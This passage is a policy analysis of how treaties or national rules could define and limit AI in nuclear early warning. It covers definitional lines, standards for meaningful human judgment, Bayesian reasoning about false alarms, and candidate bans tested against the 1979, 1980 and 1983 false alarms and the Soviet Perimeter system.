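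The matching step compares the object with stored signatures. For a plume, the signature could be a curve of brightness over the minutes the engines burn. The program measures how far the observed curve lies from each stored curve and reports the closest match, or "unknown" if none is close enough.

These steps can produce an alert without human help. Saltini and colleagues describe US systems in which data above a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, automatically generate an alert, which preset rules then classify and escalate. They add that Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, the network that combines US warning data, has algorithms that characterize potential threats. So if machine judgment includes a program's output identifying an object, it is much older than the current debate about AI.

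In the older software, unlike newer kinds, a person chose each rule in advance. This makes errors easier to trace but does not prevent them. A training tape caused a false warning of a Soviet attack in 1979, and the faulty chip caused another in 1980. Neither warning came from a bad rule for recognizing missiles, so a regulation covering only software that learns would not have prevented either one.

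### What changes when software learns its rules

To train a classifier to separate missiles from space launches, developers collect labeled examples instead of writing a rule. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new plume, the classifier might return 0.94 for "missile", 0.05 for "space launch" and 0.01 for "other".

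A program that learns from examples can find patterns that no engineer thought of, but its performance depends on those examples. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on test flights, space launches, shorter-range missiles fired in wars, and simulations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) lists the known weaknesses of learned models. They often perform badly when real conditions differ from the training data, changes too small for people to perceive may cause errors, and an attacker could corrupt the training data. Even experts often cannot explain a particular output. An enemy could also deceive a system that compares sensor data with a stored signature, but the system's owner can work out in advance which changes would do so.

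A sensor-fusion model combines data from several sensors into one result. Engineers can write one by hand using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the earlier illustration, each kind of sensor raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand and misses one attack in a hundred. An alarm from one sensor is therefore 990 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001). If the sensors' errors are independent, alarms from both multiply the odds of an attack by 990², or about 980,000.

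The result still depends on the odds of an attack before the alarms. If those odds were one in ten million, the probability of an attack after both alarms is about 9 percent. If a crisis had raised them to one in 100,000, it is about 91 percent. The sensor data are the same in both cases, and no sensor supplies the starting odds. In a hand-written program, those odds appear in the code, and somebody is responsible for them. A learned fusion model takes its starting odds from its training data. If half the training examples were attacks, its scores will be far too high on a quiet night unless the developers correct for this. Merging the data may also make the sensors less independent as checks on each other.

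A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Given the tracks and the sensor reports, it could write an attack assessment in ordinary prose. Unlike a classifier, which can only choose among its labels, it can write anything, including statements with no basis in the data. It might also leave out a caveat, or write "very likely" without having calculated a probability. The Federation's report separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which creates new text or images, but its contributors expect progress to blur the boundary.

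### What is publicly known to be in use

The Federation held an unclassified workshop in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. According to its report, they broadly agreed that AI is already part of some US nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

The workshop summary counts programmed, rule-based systems as "classic AI", and its example of current US use of AI is merging data from several command centers for early warning. Participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI. A background paper in the same report, by Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, uses "AI" in this context mainly to mean machine learning, which would exclude the summary's example. A treaty that leaves "AI" undefined is likely to be open to the same two readings.

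The difference in definitions may also explain why Shanahan and the workshop participants appear to contradict each other. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Both could be right if he meant learned models. However, Wolfsthal and Stephenson write that the US military has used "narrow AI" for years to process early-warning data, and they do not specify whether those tools were learned models.

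STRATCOM's statements suggest that its use of AI has grown. In the March 2025 posture statement, the command's annual written testimony to Congress, its commander wrote that it "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, and he described opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting them in nuclear systems. The change from "will use" to "now integral" in the March 2026 statement is the strongest official sign of growth. Hays, writing between the two statements, reported that the military was exploring AI to tell real threats from debris or solar reflections, but that the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

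Later comments have been no more specific about where the command uses AI. Admiral Richard Correll, the STRATCOM commander, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem's trade-press report *STRATCOM*. He listed these as separate efforts.

Saltini and colleagues go further, considering it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway. Part of their evidence is that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories to test their models. These laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning system, so this is weak evidence about early warning. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred much of their account because the systems are classified.

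Outsiders can determine little about the newest US warning software. The Space Force is replacing the software that processes data from its infrared satellites with a system called FORGE, which Space Systems Command expects to support the main round-the-clock warning mission by early 2027. Space Operations Command said that a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a new data-processing component in September 2025 and that the component improved speed, accuracy and cyber-resilience. Either hand-written or learned software could deliver those improvements, so the description does not reveal which kind the squadron is using.

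### Four systems and five possible lines

Four hypothetical systems illustrate where a rule could separate sensor processing from machine judgment. The first is a radar filter that removes clutter. Engineers wrote its formula, but a machine-learning program chose its settings. The others are a trained classifier that labels a plume as a missile, a model that merges satellite and radar tracks into one confidence score, and a language model that writes the assessment for the warning team.

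| What the rule covers | Tuned radar filter | Plume classifier | Fusion model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: software that learned its rules | Disputed | Covered | Covered only if learned | Covered |
| Change: software that keeps learning in service | Not covered if frozen | Not covered if frozen | Not covered if frozen | Not covered if frozen |
| Consequence: software whose errors could be catastrophic | Disputed | Probably covered | Probably covered | Depends on how leaders use it |
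| Checking: output that an operator cannot check in time | Covered | Depends on the display and the number of plumes | Probably covered | Depends on length and time |
| Function: software that characterizes, assesses or advises | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

#### Technique

A rule that separates learned from hand-written software matches what most people now mean by AI, and it singles out the programs whose errors are hardest to explain. But a tuned filter, which uses a textbook formula with settings derived from data, is hard to classify under this rule. The use of data doesn't clearly make it learned software, because engineers also use data, more slowly, to set thresholds and build stored signatures. Two officials could read the same rule and disagree in good faith about whether it covers the filter.

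A hand-written fusion model and a learned one may give the warning team the same kind of score. A rule that covered only the learned model would then treat two systems with the same influence on the president differently. That might be justified if learned software were always less reliable, but which one is more reliable would depend on the design and testing.

The line is also fairly easy to evade. Some algorithms learn a decision tree, a series of if-then questions such as whether the plume burned for more than a certain time. If an engineer copies those questions into ordinary code, an inspector would struggle to tell that a machine had found them. Wolfsthal and Stephenson add that AI may become part of core nuclear systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. A state could then cross the line without deciding to.

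#### Change after fielding

Some people worry most about software that keeps learning once it is in use, because its behavior might drift from what its testers approved. A rule against such software would be easy to write, but it would also be the easiest of the five to evade. All four systems work well if developers train them once and then freeze them, and a state that wanted a model to keep learning could retrain a copy every week and install it as a new version. Shanahan knew of no evidence that anyone had fielded a truly self-learning system, so the rule would probably prohibit nothing now in service.

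Extending the rule to every change would make it far too broad, because ordinary warning software also changes after fielding, and often should. An official working on FORGE told DefenseScoop (2025) that his team would continue "agile software development" to match new threats, and the FORGE contractor told ExecutiveGov that it could now deliver improvements continuously into the operational system.

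Even with its parameters frozen, a classifier can become less accurate when another country introduces a new type of rocket. Rather than requiring a frozen model, it is more useful to require testing of each new version, and retesting when the threats change, whether or not the software learned.

#### Consequence

Regulators in other fields often sort systems by how much harm an error could do, and Hays applies this approach to NC3. His high-risk category includes automated threat assessment and launch-on-warning decisions that depend on opaque or unverified models. He rates automated sorting of information in command centers as medium risk and routine monitoring of warning sensors as low risk.

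Such categories help in deciding where to spend effort, but they make poor definitions. The Federation's participants placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, where rule-based software merges the data, while Hays's highest category includes some of the same work if the model is opaque. The language model could belong in his middle category because it selects what leaders read. It would move into the highest if leaders treated its recommendations as authoritative under time pressure. An inspector could not predict this by examining the software, because it depends on the leaders and the circumstances.

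A false alarm from the same classifier would also be less likely to cause a hasty launch in Britain, which has no missiles in silos, than in a state that plans to launch on warning. Since each state would grade its own systems, and most of the relevant facts would be secret, a government could usually find a reason to call a system low-risk.

#### Whether an operator can check the output

The Federation's participants were less concerned about AI outputs that people could validate without time pressure than about those that support a rapid decision and that nobody could validate. This distinction comes closest to the reason for wanting people involved. But it applies to situations rather than software, so the same software may pass the test on one occasion and fail it on another.

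On Blair's timeline, the warning team has about three minutes before its first report. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check the plume classifier's label by comparing one plume's brightness curve with the stored signatures, that officer can check about six plumes. This is enough for a single unexplained launch but far too few for an attack with 200 missiles. The officer cannot make the comparison at all if the screen shows only the label.

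The fusion model is harder to check because an officer can see whether the satellite and radar tracks agree, but not why the score is 0.87 rather than 0.6. The language model's draft may be easier to check because the officer can compare each statement with the displays, although omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

The tuned filter does worst, although it is the least alarming of the four systems. It discards returns that people could not sort unaided, so nobody can review its output in real time. A strict rule would therefore forbid the kind of filtering that missile-warning radars have always used. A workable rule would have to exempt filtering and specify what data the operator sees, how many events the operator must handle and how much time the check takes. Other governments could not observe any of these conditions without access to the warning center, so a state could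 claim that its operators check everything when they only click "confirm".

#### Function

The wording is clearest when the line is based on function, because officials can apply it by looking at what the software produces, without knowing how it works. Such a line also applies equally to learned and hand-written fusion models. Militaries already divide the work in a similar way. The US, for example, distinguishes between surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment.

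The function names alone are not precise enough, however. The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyzed counts telling a launch from solar glare as detection, while others would call it characterization. A rule would be clearer if it described the software's output. It could cover any software that labels or ranks detected objects, estimates how likely an attack is, or recommends a response, whatever method its developers used. Renaming the plume classifier a "cueing tool" that assigns "priority 1" would not exempt it, because a priority is a ranking.

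This definition covers much of the software that Saltini and colleagues describe as already in service. A state could therefore accept a duty to test, explain or review all of it, but a ban that broad would shut down systems the state relies on. Any ban would need a second condition, such as the absence of a human check.

The definition leaves out tuned filters, although a filter that discards a real missile as clutter has in effect classified it. Including every program that discards data would cover nearly all radar and satellite processing, and a missile that one radar discards may still appear on a satellite or another radar. Leaving filters out therefore seems the smaller mistake, provided their owners test them for missed attacks.

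The other gap concerns language models outside the warning system. Shanahan warns that models used elsewhere in government could shape assessments that later feed into nuclear decisions, sometimes without attribution. For example, an intelligence analyst might paste a model's summary into a report that the warning team then reads without knowing where the text came from. A definition based on output covers the summary in principle, but nobody could apply it unless the analyst disclosed the source. Shanahan therefore wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

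## Standards for human judgment in attack assessment

A definition based on output determines which software a rule covers, but not what people must do with the results. Under most proposals, a person should exercise judgment before a leader acts on a warning. This requirement needs more detail, because an officer who only reads the software's label aloud to the warning conference would formally meet it.

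### What makes a judgment meaningful

A human judgment could count as meaningful if it met five conditions:

- The assessor has information that the software did not produce, such as radar data on a launch that the software classified from satellite data, or a telephone report from the sensor site.
- The assessor has enough time to compare that information with the software's result.
- The assessor's training covers how the software fails as well as how to operate it.
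- The assessor has the authority to report a different conclusion, and can do so in good faith without risking their career.
- A record shows what the software reported, who judged it, what they concluded and on what evidence.

The list combines ideas from several proposals, many of which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 distinguished meaningful human control over these weapons from perfunctory control. The International Committee of the Red Cross turned the idea into practical criteria in 2021, when it called for limits on how long and at what scale the weapons operate, and for people who can intervene or switch them off. A 2024 United Nations report, summarized in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues,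 2025), adds that operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation.

Only some of this carries over to early warning. People control a weapon by limiting or stopping it, but a warning system doesn't attack anything, and switching it off would leave the country without warning of an attack. The assessor instead needs to be able to conclude that the system is wrong.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, rewrite the Red Cross criteria along these lines. In their version, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations and filter its advice. To make this possible, they ask for three things:

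- displays that people can interpret under stress, and that slow the process down where the stakes are high
- a clear allocation of responsibility from design to operation
- training that teaches skepticism towards the software, beyond familiarity with its procedures

They want these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals.

Formal authority to disagree with the software is not enough. An operator who wrongly overrides it is personally blamed, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Unless commanders protect people who override it in good faith, accepting its recommendations will always be safer for an operator's career.

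Existing American policy does not fill the gap. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyzes intelligence or ranks courses of action. They attribute this omission to a mistaken presumption that such software preserves human judgment because it does not itself use force.

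### What the nuclear proposals ask for

The Federation of American Scientists comes closest to asking for a standard. It wants the US government to write meaningful human control into technical requirements, training protocols and operational doctrine, and to develop metrics for judging each proposed use of AI in NC3. It also wants modernized systems to distinguish human contributions from machine output, which would make a useful record possible. It recommends maintaining human expertise because people who rely on software may lose the skills they need to check it. However, the Federation does not define meaningful human control, and it urges experts to give Congress a definition.

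In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a blog post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) argues that decision-makers should never rely solely on AI, that they should always be able to check it against independent sources, and that the warning system should keep working if the AI fails. He suggests running several algorithms trained on different data, which would help if one set of data were bad. But all of them would probably make the same mistake if the satellite supplying their data were faulty, and agreement among them would not amount to human judgment.

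Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, propose a process for reaching a standard but do not specify what it should require. They suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss human control and human judgment one function at a time, separately from the autonomous-weapons talks. Meanwhile, national regulators could impose stricter requirements on AI for nuclear systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk civilian uses, and could even do so in secret.

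*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 62 percent of the 42 experts who answered the nuclear questions put automation bias under time compression among their top three risks, and 72 percent wanted confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as sharing information about its use in NC3. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, and such measures would inform other states about a system without necessarily improving the judgment of the people working within it.

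### What an alarm means

Suppose a warning system misses 1 attack in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The probability that an alarm is real depends on the prior, which is how likely an attack was that day before the alarm sounded.

If the prior probability of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a billion such days would include 1,000 with an attack. The system would detect 999 of those attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other days. Only 999 of about 11,000 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean a 9 percent chance of attack. If the prior is one in a thousand, a billion days would include a million with an attack. The system would detect 999,000 of those attacks and again raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a 99 percent chance of attack.

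By Bayes' rule, an alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 99,900 (0.999 ÷ 0.00001).

| Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Only the prior changes from row to row. People supply it, and they know whether the adversary has put its forces on alert, whether its leaders are abroad and how the latest talks went. A prior built into software was set before that day's events.

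People may also know what a real attack would look like. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty during a 1983 false alarm, doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, as Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* Suppose an assessor believes that 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number of missiles then lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. If the prior probability of an attack that day is 1 in 10,000, the probability after the alarm falls from 91 percent to 17 percent.

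A crisis makes an attack more likely, so assessors should raise their prior, but fear may push them too far. Raising it from one in a million to 1 in 1,000 changes the estimated probability of an attack after a warning from 9 percent to 99 percent without any new sensor data. A daily chance of 1 in 1,000 is also higher than it sounds, as it implies a 3 percent chance of nuclear attack over a 30-day crisis. Officials might also count evidence twice, for example by raising their estimate because of a report of missile movements that the software has already used in its score.

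False alarms may also become more common in a crisis. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a terrorist group or a smaller power might feed false data into a warning system to start a war between others. If such interference raised the false-alarm rate to 1 day in 1,000, an alarm would mean a 50 percent chance of attack, even with a prior probability of attack of 1 in 1,000.

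As a safeguard, intelligence staff could write down their estimate of the likelihood of an attack every day, before any alarm, and record the reason for any later change. The numbers would be rough, since nobody has data on how often nuclear attacks occur, but a thousandfold change within a few minutes would be obvious to everyone on the call.

Human checks also increase the risk of missing a real attack. Suppose an officer rejects nine out of ten of the system's false alarms but also one in 20 of its true ones. If the prior probability of attack is one in a million, an alarm that passes the check means a 49 percent chance of attack, compared with 9 percent without the check, but the country would miss about 51 attacks in 1,000 instead of one. This trade-off looks good to a state that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, and much worse to one that plans to launch before the warheads land.

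### Whether there is time

A state can arrange training, the authority to disagree and record-keeping before any alarm. Independent information and time are harder to guarantee in the roughly three minutes that Blair allows before the first report. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes and new software that no longer shows him the raw data. He wonders whether the alarm is an error but cannot find out.

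Because a standard cannot speed up the arrival of radar data, a workable one would let the first report go out on time, labeled as unconfirmed. The full standard would apply to the assessment that describes an attack as confirmed. If the missile came from a submarine close to the coast, the leader might have only the first report, but would know that it was unconfirmed.

A rule could instead set a minimum time. For autonomous weapons, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before a lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defense. An auditor can easily check whether a minimum was met, but a minimum does not ensure that the person uses the time well. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds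 on each target marked by Israel's Lavender software, checking only that the target was male. That review would meet a five-second minimum. For attack assessment, a better minimum would be the time trained officers need to compare two sources during exercises.

### Slower launch postures as an alternative

Some critics think better procedures cannot solve a problem caused by the deadline. Falcone and colleagues want the United States to replace launch under attack with the "decide under attack" posture proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander. On receiving a warning, the president could order some or all of the forces to carry out a delayed strike. They would do so even if the president died or lost contact with them, but the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. The warning officer could then report an alarm immediately and continue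 to check it.

Falcone and colleagues argue that the United States can wait. They cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would then have more warheads per target than before the strike, because many Russian silos would be empty.

Their proposal has a weakness by its own standards, because a delayed order takes effect unless someone cancels it, which moves the president from in the loop to on the loop. If an attacker faked a signal on several systems and then cut communications, the cancellation might not arrive. Falcone and colleagues recognize this danger but reply that other means of communication would still work, because no real attack would have taken place. A president could avoid the problem by waiting to give any order, but would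 then risk dying before giving one.

States are also unlikely to adopt a slower posture soon. Su and colleagues find that states appear to be holding more firmly to launching on warning or under attack. They note that the United States claims China may be moving towards such a posture, and that some analysts argue India is building the capability. A slower posture and the standard for human judgment complement each other. A state that waited would still need sound judgment about who had attacked it, and waiting would make the standard easier to follow because the state could reject an alarm without losing its chance to respond.

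Others reply that AI could gain time without any change in nuclear posture. Messmer argues that models can find patterns faster than people and analyze more of the data, which could give leaders longer to decide and to de-escalate. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this because high accuracy in tests does not rule out a rare false alarm. People would still have to check each warning, which could use up the time saved, and software that cannot explain its results would take even longer to check.

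On Blair's timeline, software that moved the first report from minute 4 to minute 2 would give leaders two more minutes with an unconfirmed warning, but confirmation would come no sooner if it depended on radar. AI could help more where processing causes the delay, such as in sorting hundreds of tracks, or in spotting preparations before a launch.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that faster analysis might simply encourage faster decisions. The Federation therefore recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine or organization that could achieve the same benefit at lower risk. A standard could also require that any time the software saves be spent checking its results.

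### Why Russia rejects the terms

Russia has explained its objections most fully in relation to autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia said it was inappropriate to introduce the terms "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement" into the discussion. It argued that these terms, which it said "individual States" promote, have no general relation to law and only politicize the debate. It also warned against dividing weapons into good and bad according to one group of states' preferences.

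Russia accepts human control as a constraint but wants each state to choose its form, including indirect forms such as reliable design, limits on targets, realistic testing or trained operators. It considers existing law sufficient and new rules premature. It also argues that more human involvement is not always safer, because machines can make fewer errors than people, whose mental or physical state may affect their performance. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) summarizes the position as requiring that people remain accountable for lethal force while letting each state decide how.

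Russia is right that "meaningful" has no settled legal definition. The United States made a similar complaint about a rival phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", during the 2025 talks in Geneva, calling it a new term that states interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Treaties can give new terms a legal meaning, so these complaints are a reason to define the terms. Su and colleagues report that some analysts attribute Russia's reluctance partly to a desire for strategic advantage.

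A bigger problem for attack assessment is that the Russian submission also lists, among its measures for reducing risk, giving priority to AI for gathering and processing the information that supports military decisions. This standard would therefore regulate a kind of use that Russia treats as a precaution. The submission concerned autonomous weapons in general, though, and Russia may be more cautious about nuclear ones. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical". The word "currently" leaves room for a later change, and he was talking about the decision itself, not the assessment that informs it.

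Some of the content may still be negotiable. Russia's list includes trained operators, comprehensive testing and continuous monitoring by an operator, and its submission makes a specific official responsible for each use of a weapon. These measures overlap with the conditions on training and records, but the submission has no equivalent to the conditions on independent information and the authority to disagree. A text that listed measures and avoided the word "meaningful" would address Russia's complaint about vocabulary, but not its claim that each state should decide how to exercise control.

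### The four tests applied

A standard that required only "meaningful human judgment" would be too vague. A much clearer one would spell out the conditions, for example: "No one may report a nuclear attack to a national leader as confirmed unless a named, trained person has compared the software's result with data from another kind of sensor and recorded a conclusion." An officer who only reads out the software's label clearly breaks this rule. So does an officer who checks only the raw infrared satellite data that the software used, because a faulty sensor would distort both assessments. If the rule asked only for information that the software did not produce, the second officer could claim to comply.

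Some countries could meet the standard more easily than others. The United States already requires dual phenomenology and holds voice conferences with its sensor sites, so it would mainly need to add the record, the training and the protection for people who disagree. China would find it harder if Richter and Tom are right that it probably lacks a second type of sensor. India and Pakistan would have the most difficulty. Su and colleagues note that, after the two countries' conflict in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could meet the conditions in that time, so almost every warning would go out as unconfirmed.

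Other governments could check very little. They could read a published rule and perhaps a training syllabus, but the records that show whether officers follow the rule would also reveal how the warning system performs. A state could claim full compliance while its officers accepted every result the system gave them.

Acceptability to states is the hardest test, at least for a binding text. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that resolution 80/23, which calls for human control and oversight, passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

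The autonomous-weapons talks offer little more encouragement. According to the Ukrainian news report *Росія не зняла заперечень* (РБК-Україна), in September 2026 the United States and Russia removed from a draft the requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. For weapons, this requirement is the closest equivalent of a human check on attack assessment. However, the report lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference agreed in November only to spend two more years developing an instrument, whose legal status remains open.

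A state could adopt a national standard without other states' agreement. The United States, Britain and France could use the five conditions to define the human involvement they have already promised. Russia and China could then describe their own safeguards without accepting Western terms.

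## Bans on fully automated threat characterization

A ban on fully automated threat characterization could be much shorter than a standard for human judgment, because it would only have to state what software may never do alone, while a standard has to describe how people should assess a warning. Few authors have explicitly proposed such a ban. Most who want a prohibition would apply it to the launch of nuclear weapons and leave the identification of an attack to other measures.

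### Who has asked for a ban

The nearest thing to a ban is a principle in the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a brief that came out of three years of meetings among experts from the P5 countries. The principle would keep people in control of all nuclear decisions, "including assessment of inputs from AI decision support systems". The brief also recommends that states using probabilistic AI to detect threats have a second source of input for comparison. A state that followed both points could not treat the software's result as an attack assessment. But the brief's list of prohibitions covers other things, such as cyberattacks on another state's NC3 and AI that could start a pre-emptive strike by itself.

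Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, use stronger language. They want the United States to "prohibit or place extremely stringent constraints" on AI in the riskiest areas of military decision-making. They do not list those areas, but early warning would probably be one, since their first example of the danger is an AI system reporting an enemy launch, and they think people would be unlikely to dispute the report.

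Other proposals concern later steps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative advises against using AI in automated retaliatory launch and suggests a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues recommend a similar ban as an achievable near-term goal. Guerra's *Modernizing Arms Control* (2025) calls for US legislation against fully autonomous systems. Kimball wants "firebreaks" in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use or escalation without human approval. However, he expects AI to keep assisting early warning, physically disconnected from launch authority. None of these proposals would clearly stop software from determining that an attack is under way.

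### Four versions

Since nobody has published a detailed text, a ban could take at least four forms.

An assessor rule would prohibit issuing an attack assessment without a named human assessor. A system could not send "attack under way, high confidence" to military commands as a finished judgment, but it could still issue automatic alerts and sort data before a person looks at the screen. Naming the assessor makes someone accountable. In the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI almost everywhere in NC3. She conceded that if AI had contributed to leaders' picture of a crisis and something went wrong, it would not always be possible to trace who was responsible.

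A head-of-state rule would bar machine-only warnings from reaching a national leader. It is narrower than a general ban because software could still send its own assessments to commands, air-defense units and allies. The rule would forbid an automatic message to the president's phone, but it would be harder to apply to a live display of missile tracks in front of the president, which would have the same effect even though no one sent it as a warning.

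An alert rule would prohibit any system from automatically changing the alert level of nuclear forces in response to a machine's warning. Software could not order bombers into the air or mobile launchers out of their garrisons. A person could still give the same orders after glancing at an unchecked display. Drafters would need to limit the rule to nuclear forces, because some missile-defense interceptors can already launch without a person's approval.

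A ban on learned models would exclude software that learned its rules from data from threat characterization. It would forbid a trained plume classifier even if three officers checked every result, but would allow a hand-written program to characterize an attack without human supervision. It therefore would not ban full automation as such, and enforcing it would require distinguishing learned software from hand-written programs, which is difficult.

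### Three false alarms and Perimeter

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and ICBMs, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers contacted the sensor sites, which had seen no launches, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack.

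On June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar, in a communications device, had put twos where the messages should have had zeros. NORAD's own sensors showed nothing, and the alert ended. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate and concluded that year that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors.

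One false alarm, probably in June 1980 although accounts differ on the date, came closer to reaching the president. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounts in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. The aide called again to say that it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Had Brzezinski dialed a minute earlier, Carter would have heard about the attack from a trusted adviser who was relying on a trusted aide, though neither had checked the warning.

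The 1983 alarm was different because the sensor itself was wrong. According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles in flight, and the software gave the alert its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov doubted the alert partly because it showed so few missiles, and he reported a fault. Paul Scharre said in the CSIS debate that Petrov also knew the satellite system was new and that new systems often malfunction.

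Nazir and Imtiaz write that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed the warning on. This seems too strong, because his superiors would have had to believe the report, and ground radars would have shown nothing a few minutes later. But he did stop the error before it reached people who had less time and knew less about the satellites.

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the early 1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers said after the Cold War that leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and ground shocks. If they detected explosions and the links to the General Staff had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.

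Accounts disagree about the crew's role. An opinion article in 19FortyFive, a defense website, describes a system that launches ICBMs automatically once someone has activated it and communications fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) says Perimeter generally has a human in the loop but could be fully automated. The second account fits better with what the former officers said, but outsiders cannot tell how Russia would operate the system today.

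| Case | Assessor rule | Head-of-state rule | Alert rule | Learned-model ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, training data | No difference: officers made the assessment | No difference: no warning reached Carter | No difference: people ordered the flights | No difference: the input was wrong |
| 1980, faulty chip | No difference: officers made the assessment | No difference: a person would have made the call to Carter | No difference: people gave the orders to bomber crews | No difference: the hardware failed |
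| 1983, Soviet satellites | Would have protected Petrov's role if anyone had tried to automate it | No difference: the warning stopped below the leadership | No known automatic change to forbid | No difference: the software predated modern learned models |
| Perimeter | The duty crew could probably count as assessors | Does not apply: the system assumes that leaders are unreachable | Might forbid the automatic transfer of launch authority | No difference: the known triggers are simple conditions |

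No version of the ban would have prevented any of the three false alarms. The assessor rule could have preserved the step at which people caught them, but only if those people had a way to find out that the machine was wrong. In 1979 and 1980 they could telephone the sensor sites, and in 1983 Petrov could draw on his knowledge of the satellites and of how a real attack would probably look. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that an official who receives a 94 percent probability from a deep-learning model is in a much weaker position, because nobody can reconstruct how the model produced the number. This is the best argument for the learned-model ban, even though none of the three false alarms involved such a model.

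The cases also show two weaknesses in the wording. If Brzezinski had reached Carter, the call would have complied with a rule against "machine-only" warnings, so the head-of-state rule should require someone to assess the warning, not just pass it on. The alert rule would not have covered the steps US forces took in 1979 and 1980, because people ordered them.

A stricter alert rule could forbid any increase in readiness until someone has checked the warning. But bombers on the ground are easy targets for missiles from nearby submarines, and starting their engines early may save them. A sensible compromise would allow protective steps that commanders can reverse within minutes, such as starting engines, but require a check before steps that an adversary could mistake for preparations to attack, such as sending bombers into the air.

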